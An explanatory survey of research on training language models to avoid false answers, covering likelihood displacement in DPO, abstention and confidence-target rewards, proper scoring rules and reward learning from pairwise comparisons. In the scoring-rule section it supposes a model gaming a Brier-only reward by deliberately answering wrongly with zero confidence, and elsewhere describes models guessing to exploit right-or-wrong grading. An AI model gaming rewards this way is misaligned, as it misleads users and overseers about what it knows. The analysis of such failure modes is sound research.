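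It happens because the network computes one internal state for the prompt and scores every possible token against it, so the scores are not separate. For example, the state might vary along a single line from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training has to push the state towards agreement. Moving it one unit raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but also makes the model more likely to say "Yes".

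Razin and colleagues observed this in practice. They gave models a statement, asked them to reply in one word whether they agreed, and trained on a single prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

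In a more realistic experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. Both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

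To fix this, they measured how similar the two replies in each pair are in the model's internal states and trained only on the 5% of pairs that differ most, and refusal rates rose. Adding ordinary imitation of the preferred reply also prevented the drop but improved refusals less.

Neither experiment involves factual questions. Similar wording is not enough to predict displacement, so two answers that differ only in a date will not necessarily cause it. In further tests by Razin and colleagues, the number of edits between two replies predicted displacement poorly, while the similarity of the model's internal states predicted it well. If near misses do produce similar internal states, the most instructive wrong answers may also be the riskiest to pair with right ones. Razin and colleagues do not claim that harmful displacement always occurs, and they note that DPO has often worked well. They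 left KTO for future work.

### What the convergence results cover

None of the theorems about these objectives gives a number of labels sufficient to bring a model's rate of false statements below a chosen level. The simplest penalty has no minimum, because log p_y, the log-probability of the penalised answer, can fall without limit. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that many penalties reverse the sign of the learning rate, so the convergence guarantees of ordinary training no longer apply.

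Zhang and colleagues prove how fast a model drifts from its starting point under such penalties. Their theorem covers logistic regression, a simple two-class model, with nearly orthogonal inputs and no more training examples than input dimensions. When training reverses the loss, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under negative preference optimisation (NPO), it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore multiplies the distance by about a thousand with the reversed loss and, ignoring constants, by two with NPO. The theorem bounds the damage to the model but does not address whether its new answers are true.

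For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example loses its influence once training has made it far more or far less likely than it was under the starting model. This helps if the label is wrong, but hurts if the example is correct and hard to learn. They prove another theorem about prompts with two answers on which raters disagree. Suppose 60% prefer answer A, but the starting model favours B by more than about 58 to 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO's objective still favours B, whereas a KTO update shifts probability from B towards A. The theorem doesn't establish where training ends, and the update favours the majority's answer even if that answer is wrong.

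Sample-complexity guarantees exist for DPO and its variants, but Razin and colleagues say these guarantees require training data that meet strict structural conditions, data that represent the possible answers well enough, or new comparisons collected during training. Their own theorems describe how the probabilities change at a single instant, in a simplified network whose internal states can vary freely.

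## Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

Penalising a model's wrong answers about facts it doesn't know helps mainly if the model learns to abstain. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation can't teach a model when to abstain but reinforcement learning can.

### How imitation can teach guessing

Schulman's argument, as The Decoder reports it, starts from a mismatch between the facts a model has stored and the facts known to the people who write its training answers. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the spin-off film about Han Solo with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text covered the film, the example teaches the model to state a fact it has stored. If not, the example teaches it to produce a title without any basis, and it may then answer other questions the same way. The writers can't avoid such examples because they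 don't know which facts the model has stored.

A model that invents titles will mostly earn low scores under reinforcement learning. Schulman therefore proposed using imitation to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and added that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so it first needs some training by imitation. He also argued from learning theory that negative feedback strengthens a learner, but he thought the mismatch in knowledge might matter more. Readers of his post raised two objections. One was that if fine-tuning changes the whole network, the model may learn the new fact, as it would in pretraining. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the model trained only by imitation hallucinated less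 than the RLHF models, though another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) has since tested parts of Schulman's argument by fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, the study found that such training can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. The later rise fits Schulman's argument, but the initial fall suggests that a short period of imitation may still help.

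*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on four sets of factual questions. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from memory with no further training, 53.1% of its answers were wrong and it abstained on 14.8% of questions. After it was trained to imitate correct answers, it never abstained and was wrong 75.2% of the time, which supports Schulman. But reinforcement learning that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else also eliminated abstention, and it left 63.3% of answers wrong. An RLHF baseline was wrong 57.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning corrects guessing only if the reward makes abstaining better than a bad guess.

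### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is sure that at least one of finitely many possible answers is correct, but doesn't know which, it must assign at least one of them a positive probability p of being correct. Giving that answer earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

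The best guess at a birthday earns at least 1/365 of a point on average. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web. If the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The proof concerns the best possible score and doesn't show how strongly training pushes a model towards guessing. Wei and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Eight random guesses at a birthday include the right one only about 2% of the time. Otherwise, every attempt gets the same score, whether it is a guess or an abstention, so the comparison provides no training signal. The model therefore probably learns to guess mostly from questions it sometimes gets right, and then guesses on others too.

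Training can also worsen calibration. The best-known example is GPT-4, whose calibration declined after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 report showed this in two plots of accuracy against the probability the model gave its answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites the report as evidence that standard rewards often erode calibration. However, the plots don't isolate the effect of right-or-wrong grading, and they show answer probabilities, not the confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

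Grading also matters after training, because developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Even on that scale, "I don't know" might score lower than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

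Research on abstention has since adopted scores that penalise errors, but accuracy still influences which methods researchers choose. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of their training method and chose the one with the highest accuracy when the model had to answer every question. They reasonably wanted to preserve the model's ability to answer, but their choice shows how hard it is to stop optimising for accuracy.

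### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each test question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the target and abstain when it is below it.

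| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds. A target of zero is equivalent to right-or-wrong grading. Abstaining is better than guessing a birthday at random if the target is above about 0.3%.

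Some school and university entrance exams penalise wrong answers in a similar way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that each question should state the target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains scores best under a low penalty, so developers may disagree about which penalty is fair. If the target is explicit, one model can adapt and score best at every target. They call this *behavioural calibration* and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets.

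Such an audit needs care, because a model can meet the target on average without following the rule. A model that gives 80 answers it is sure of and 20 that are coin flips is right 90% of the time. This meets a target of 0.9, but the model should have abstained on all 20 coin flips. The scoring formula reveals the problem, because the model loses an average of four points on each coin flip.

### Paying for honest confidence

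A model can also state its confidence as a number and leave the decision to the user. Training then has to reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

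Damani and colleagues combine this score with the usual reward for correctness. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term on the right vanishes when q = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% probability of being right and another 30%, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Stating 90% confidence in the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.27.

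Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

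*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reward is closely related to confidence targets. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied learning without a checker.) The paper rescales the rewards at target t to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the decision rule unchanged. If the model states confidence q and the system gives its answer only when t is at most q, then averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in Damani and colleagues' formula. Training with this reward therefore gives equal weight to every level of user caution.

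The calculation describes an ideal model answering questions like those in training, with a grader that is always right. The reward does not add facts the model lacks. A model that gives a random date for every unknown birthday and states a confidence of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but it still doesn't know the date. The calculation also doesn't establish that confidence learned on one kind of question will be accurate on another. In practice, p is the probability that the grader will accept the answer, so if the grader accepts a common misconception as correct, the best policy is to state the misconception with full confidence. Raters who prefer confident answers would distort p in a similar way.

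### Three-way rewards in practice

Wei and colleagues tested a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a fixed confidence target of 50%. They compared it with right-or-wrong rewards and with a more careful form of imitation, in which they asked the model each training question 256 times and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if the model never got it right. This method gives the people preparing the data some of the information that Schulman said they lacked.

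The table gives averages over the four sets of questions, in percent, for models answering from memory.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Correct | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 28.6 | 0.8 |
| Imitation with "I don't know" | 33.5 | 19.9 | 46.6 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 78.9 |
| Three-way reward | 20.5 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 12.9 | 18.6 | 68.5 |

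With the three-way reward, Llama's share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower than with right-or-wrong rewards, and Qwen's was 10.0 points lower. If the models trained with the three-way reward had only withheld some of the other models' answers, about 12% of the answers withheld by Llama and 15% of those withheld by Qwen would have been right. At a target of 50%, those answers were worth withholding, so the loss doesn't necessarily show that the models were too cautious. Training by imitation with "I don't know" lost many more correct answers, which supports Schulman's view that reinforcement learning is better at teaching a model when to abstain.

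After three-way training, both models still answered too many hard questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama answered 24.2% of the questions and got about a third of those right. Qwen answered 8.9% and got 40% of those right, so both models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama answered 18.8% of questions wrongly under the three-way reward, compared with 47.7% under the right-or-wrong reward. Its correct answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%.

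Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) vary the reward for abstaining in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*. They report that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Too much abstention can be hard to undo. If a model abstains in every attempt at a question, all its rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the model can't discover that it would have been right. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) points to this kind of collapse. Goldberg described the reverse problem. A model that abstains in 1% of its attempts has about an 8% chance of abstaining at least once in eight tries, so it rarely learns that abstaining can score better than answering.

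### Does stated confidence carry over?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their combined reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when information was missing. In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on its own task and on several other kinds of question. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.10 means a gap of ten percentage points.

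| Training task and reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, combined reward after imitation | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

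The combined reward had little effect on accuracy on the training task. On other tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, to 21 or 25 percentage points, which is still large. The last row shows that better calibration can come with worse answers. That model first imitated solutions and written analyses of uncertainty for 500 examples, and its accuracy on other tasks was about nine points lower than with correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made it forget earlier abilities.

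The comparison somewhat overstates the combined reward's advantage, because the researchers asked the correctness-only models for a confidence number they had never learned to give. A fairer comparison is with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the HotpotQA model's answers are right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other tasks, not much worse than the combined reward's, though it requires a second large model.

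A model can also be well calibrated without giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always claims 50% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the combined reward gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

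Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics with rewards of the same family. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, they measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves when the model may abstain, averaged over all targets. The logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. These figures compare each model with its own starting point, so they don't show that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5.

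Without further training, the small model had a calibration error on the factual questions in SimpleQA similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging evidence of transfer from mathematics to facts, but it doesn't show that the model's stated confidence could distinguish its few correct answers from its errors. A model that gets very few answers right can achieve a low calibration error by stating low confidence every time.

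### Following a target in the prompt

Wu and colleagues had first tried, without success, to train the same model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' penalties. On a mathematics competition test, the model's abstention rate hardly changed with the target, and it abstained too often even at a target of zero, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from mixing many targets in training.

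He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are wrong and the other six abstain. At a target of 0.5, each wrong answer earns −1 and has an adjusted reward of −1.73. At a target of 0.9, each wrong answer earns −9, but the standard deviation is nine times larger, so the adjusted reward is again −1.73. The same cancellation occurs in every group with only two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes (correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions), and such groups were rare.

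They fix this by leaving out the division, but the large penalties at high targets then make training unstable. They therefore multiply all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This factor scales the rewards for answering and abstaining equally, so it doesn't affect which option is better.

They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA. The smaller model now responded to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested in the prompt. When the models had to answer every question, their accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of models trained only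 for correctness.

The method worked best in mathematics. On two years of AIME problems, accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, even when the target was as high as 0.95, which was above any target used in training. At low targets, the model withheld many wrong answers and still gave nearly as many correct ones as before.

On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, the results were much weaker. He et al. found that, compared with training for correctness alone, the average shortfall from the target accuracy went from 0.389 to 0.381 for the smaller model and from 0.372 to 0.368 for the larger one. Both models abstained more, which improved their average scores from −0.213 to −0.107 for the smaller model and from −0.309 to −0.132 for the larger one, but these were still below the zero that a model would have scored by always abstaining.

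He and colleagues explain that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for separating questions a model can answer from those it can't. But missing knowledge alone can't explain negative scores, because a model that recognised what it didn't know would abstain. The models' training may be partly responsible, since they trained on mathematics and questions about supplied paragraphs, which give little practice in judging what they remember. Model size may also matter. In the *Nature* experiment described earlier, when GPT-5 had to give the same answer twice to SimpleQA questions, about 75% of the answers it kept were right.

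## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

The rewards for abstention and honest confidence require a grader who can tell right answers from wrong ones. In RLHF, developers usually have only raters' choices between two answers, and they fit a reward model to those choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how many comparisons this takes and when a policy can safely rely on the result. (This is a different Zhu from the one who studied training on wrong answers alone.)

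### From choices to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every answer a to a prompt has a hidden reward r(a). A rater prefers a to b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher is chosen 95% of the time. Raters' inconsistency is useful because the share who choose an answer indicates how much better it is than the other.

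Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear. A known function φ turns a prompt s and an answer a into d numbers, called features, and the reward is their weighted sum, r(s, a) = θ*·φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ*. For a language model, the features could be the internal state just before the last layer. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the set of weights that makes the raters' choices most probable. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so computing θ̂ amounts to logistic regression on x_i, the difference between the two answers' features in comparison i.

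### What the error bound measures

Zhu and colleagues show that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}.$$

(The full version has an extra term for directions that the data don't cover.) The left side is the estimation error, measured in the norm set by the data. This is the typical error in the estimated reward gap between two answers, averaged over the pairs that raters compared, so it doesn't cover other pairs.

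On the right side, n is under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The dimension d counts the unknown weights. If nothing connects a million people's birthdays, each birthday needs its own features, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of birthdays, as it did with truth labels. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% takes only about as many extra comparisons as adding four features. C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

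The remaining factor, γ, is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over all possible reward gaps. If the largest possible gap is R, then γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), so the number of comparisons grows roughly as e^(2R). (The lemma in the paper prints half the exponent that its proof establishes.)

| Largest gap R | How often the better answer wins at that gap | Comparisons needed, relative to R = 1 |
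|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 875 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 19 million |

The slope matters because it takes a great many comparisons to tell large reward gaps apart. An answer that is five points better and one that is ten points better both win nearly every time. If a rater always prefers a true answer to a false one, the implied gap is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even though no rater could be more informative about which answer is true. The exponential factor reflects the difficulty of measuring the size of a gap, which is often harder than finding out which answer is better.

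A linear reward on the internal state of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, has 3,072 features. With R = 2, δ = 5% and C set to 1, the bound gives about 28 million comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1. With R = 5, it gives about 7 billion. These are upper bounds, so a developer may need far fewer.

The guarantee is weaker for reward models that are not linear in their weights, such as a neural network whose weights are all trained. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for these models, but with an additional term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

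### How a good estimate can pick a bad answer

A policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward can fail even when the error is small. Zhu and colleagues prove this with one prompt, four answers and three features, one of which is zero for every answer. Their features are abstract. For illustration, suppose the first marks an invented reference and the second marks a worked example. The weights are −1 for the reference and 0.1 for the example.

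| Answer | Invented reference | Worked example | True reward | Estimate after an unlucky choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Raters compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. A and B both contain an invented reference, so only the comparison of B with C provides information about references. C is better, but the rater still has a 27% chance of picking B. If the rater picks B, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives invented references the highest weight that the limits on θ allow. The policy then chooses A, which is one point worse than D, and millions more comparisons between A and B won't change that. According to the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the proof covers only n above 500.

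The error bound holds throughout. The weight on references is wrong by about 2.4, but it affects only one of the n comparisons, so it adds about 2.4/√n to the error, or about 0.024 at 10,000 comparisons.

A *pessimistic* policy avoids this failure. It is the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all weights compatible with the error bound. In the example, the uncertainty about the rewards of A and B never shrinks, because it depends on a single comparison. In a linear model, however, D's reward exceeds C's by exactly as much as A's exceeds B's, and raters compared A with B n − 1 times. The uncertainty about D therefore shrinks as 1/√n, even though no rater saw D. With enough comparisons, the pessimistic policy chooses D.

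The general guarantee is

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi^{*}-v)\big\|,$$

where the loss is how far the policy's average true reward falls short of the best policy's. Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the comparisons, φ̄* is the average feature list of the best policy's answers, and v is a baseline feature list that the developer chooses. The last factor measures coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the answers the best policy would give. (This form of the bound requires that Σ be invertible.)

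The proof assumes that the true weights are compatible with the error bound, so no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's pessimistic score is at least as high as the best policy's, so its loss is at most the difference between the best policy's true reward and pessimistic score. This limit doesn't depend on errors about answers the best policy wouldn't give.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of √(d/n) times the coverage factor in the worst case. This lower bound doesn't contain γ, so it doesn't show that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

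The counterexample is extreme, since a developer could ask raters about references more than once. But a reward with thousands of features will probably have some that the comparisons hardly cover, and a policy trained to maximize the estimated reward will tend to find them. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm for calculating a pessimistic score may not be directly usable with neural networks, and suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the starting model, serves as a rough substitute.

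*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives that suggestion some support. It includes the KL penalty in the objective and proves that a policy can then use the plain estimate without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight 1/η, the best policy can change any answer's probability by at most a factor of e^η, or about 2.7 when η = 1. This limits how far the policy can shift toward an answer whose reward is overestimated. Under this objective, halving the permitted loss doubles the number of comparisons needed, rather than quadrupling it.

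This doesn't contradict the counterexample, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty also prevents the policy from eliminating false answers. Suppose the starting model is wrong half the time and the reward is exactly 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. At η = 1, the best policy is still wrong 27% of the time.

### Choosing what to compare

With a fixed set of comparisons, the guarantee depends on coverage. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it is unclear how to obtain data with good coverage in advance. Their learner chooses the comparisons itself, repeatedly searching for two policies whose outputs differ most in the directions that earlier pairs cover least. Once it has collected all the pairs, raters judge them in one batch, and the learner fits the reward by maximum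 likelihood.

Coming within ε of the best policy this way takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring several other factors. Here κ is 1/γ, which again grows exponentially with the reward range. The learner then acts on the plain estimate. It needs no pessimism because its pairs cover every direction in which the policies' outputs can differ, and that coverage in effect adds the second factor of d. Zhan and colleagues also consider raters who compare single steps instead of whole sequences. The exponent then depends on how much reward one bad step can lose, which is often less than the total reward at stake.

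Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed the exponential growth altogether. They attribute the growth to comparisons against weak answers and identify questions with a unique correct solution as a hard case. Suppose the model's current answer has a reward of 6, a better answer has 8, and a weak answer has 0. The current answer loses to the weak one about once in 404 comparisons and the better answer about once in 2,982, so it is hard to tell from these comparisons which of the two is better. If raters compare the two directly, the better answer wins 88% of the time.

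Their algorithm therefore works in intervals and uses the policy from one interval as the opponent in the next. The proof relies on a lemma about opponents of similar strength. If the current answer is at most one point better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially in R. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures performance by win rates instead of rewards.

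This makes reliable raters an advantage again, which matters for factual accuracy. But raters can only choose among the answers they see, so a better choice of which answers to compare won't help if the model never writes the right date.

### When scores are available

Developers sometimes have numerical scores and still turn them into comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, asked when this helps. They compared fitting a reward to the scores with fitting it to the differences between scores of answers to the same prompt. In their model, the average score for answer a to prompt x is f(x, a) + b(x), where b depends only on the prompt. For example, raters may score every answer to a dull question two points lower. Taking differences cancels this offset, which doesn't affect which answer is best but can distort the fitted reward if the candidate rewards don't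 allow for it.

For a finite set of candidate rewards, Lee and colleagues prove that taking differences removes the error caused by the offset, and they construct a case in which fitting the scores fails but fitting the differences succeeds. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. Taking differences discards the information in the absolute scores, and the differences provide little information if the answers to each prompt are nearly alike.

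A simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt shows both effects. With no offset, fitting the scores worked better in every run where the data contained any contrasting answers to the same prompt. When such contrasts were rare, at 2%, fitting the differences became better as the offset grew.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on 1,000 real prompts, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored by three existing reward models instead of people. Fitting the differences was significantly better for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the loss from choosing a suboptimal answer by 9.7% to 24.0%. Neither method used the Bradley-Terry loss in this test, and whether the same trade-off holds for that loss remains open.

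The offset b doesn't matter for choosing the best available answer, but it may contain the most important information about factual reliability. Two false answers that score 2 and 3 out of 10 differ by 1, as do two true answers that score 8 and 9.

### Two false answers

These bounds show how well a learner can recover the reward behind the raters' choices, whether or not that reward favors true answers. If raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, more comparisons only make the estimate of that preference more accurate.

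Even if the raters judge by truth, comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to every answer's reward leaves the differences unchanged. Zhu and colleagues fix the constant by convention, requiring the weights to sum to zero. If each answer has its own weight, an answer that is better than the average of those on offer then gets a positive reward, even if they are all false.

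Suppose raters prefer 15 June to 3 July, the two wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, 73% of the time. The true rewards could be −4 for 15 June and −5 for 3 July, both far below anything a rater would accept. They could also be 0.5 and −0.5, as they might be if 15 June were correct. The comparisons would look the same in both cases, so the convention would yield 0.5 and −0.5 for both.

The missing constant also has no effect on training, as Lee and colleagues note. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^r and rescales, so a constant added to every r cancels out. The table shows the effect of training on a model that starts undecided between the two dates, with and without "I don't know" as a third option. In the column where raters favour abstaining, they prefer "I don't know" to 15 June 88% of the time. In the last column, they consider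 it no better than 3 July.

| Answer | Two dates only: before | After | With "I don't know": before | After, raters favour abstaining | After, raters dislike abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July (false) | 50% | 26.9% | 45% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| 15 June (false) | 50% | 73.1% | 45% | 33.2% | 69.0% |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 10% | 54.6% | 5.6% |
| Share of false answers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 45.4% | 94.4% |

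If the two dates are the only possible answers, training raises the average reward but leaves the error rate at 100%. Adding "I don't know" as a third option halves the error rate if raters prefer it to a false date, but makes the outcome worse if they don't.

"I don't know" can therefore supply the missing zero point. If raters consistently rank it below every true answer and above every false one, comparing an answer with "I don't know" is equivalent to labeling it true or false. Raters must then know whether the answer is true, just as they would to label it.

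The strength of these preferences also sets a confidence target, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. Let u be the reward gap between a true answer and "I don't know", and w the gap between "I don't know" and a false answer. Without a KL penalty, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering when pu > (1 − p)w, or p > w/(u + w). Suppose raters prefer a true answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a false answer 75% of the time. The gaps are then about 2.9 and 1.1, and the target is about 27%. For a target of 75%, w would have to be three times u, so raters would have to prefer "I don't know" to a false answer much more consistently than they prefer a true answer to "I don't know". If raters always make both choices, both gaps are infinite and the comparisons don't determine a target.

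Ranking more answers at once doesn't by itself supply a zero point. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had raters rank several answers and split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large amounts of data than splitting it, but a ranking of nine false answers still doesn't show that they are false.

Comparisons across prompts could determine more of the reward. Zhu and colleagues mention that their results extend to raters who compare answers to different questions. If enough such comparisons link the prompts, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole reward model, and a modest number of truth labels might be enough to set it. But people may not be able to make such comparisons sensibly.

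A reward model can also learn signs of truth from prompts with one true and one false answer, and then score both answers low when both are false. Some of its absolute scores may therefore be meaningful in practice. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalise a reward model for scoring every answer to a hard question too highly, so a developer would have to check the scores against truth labels before using them to decide when to abstain.

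### What comparisons convey that labels don't

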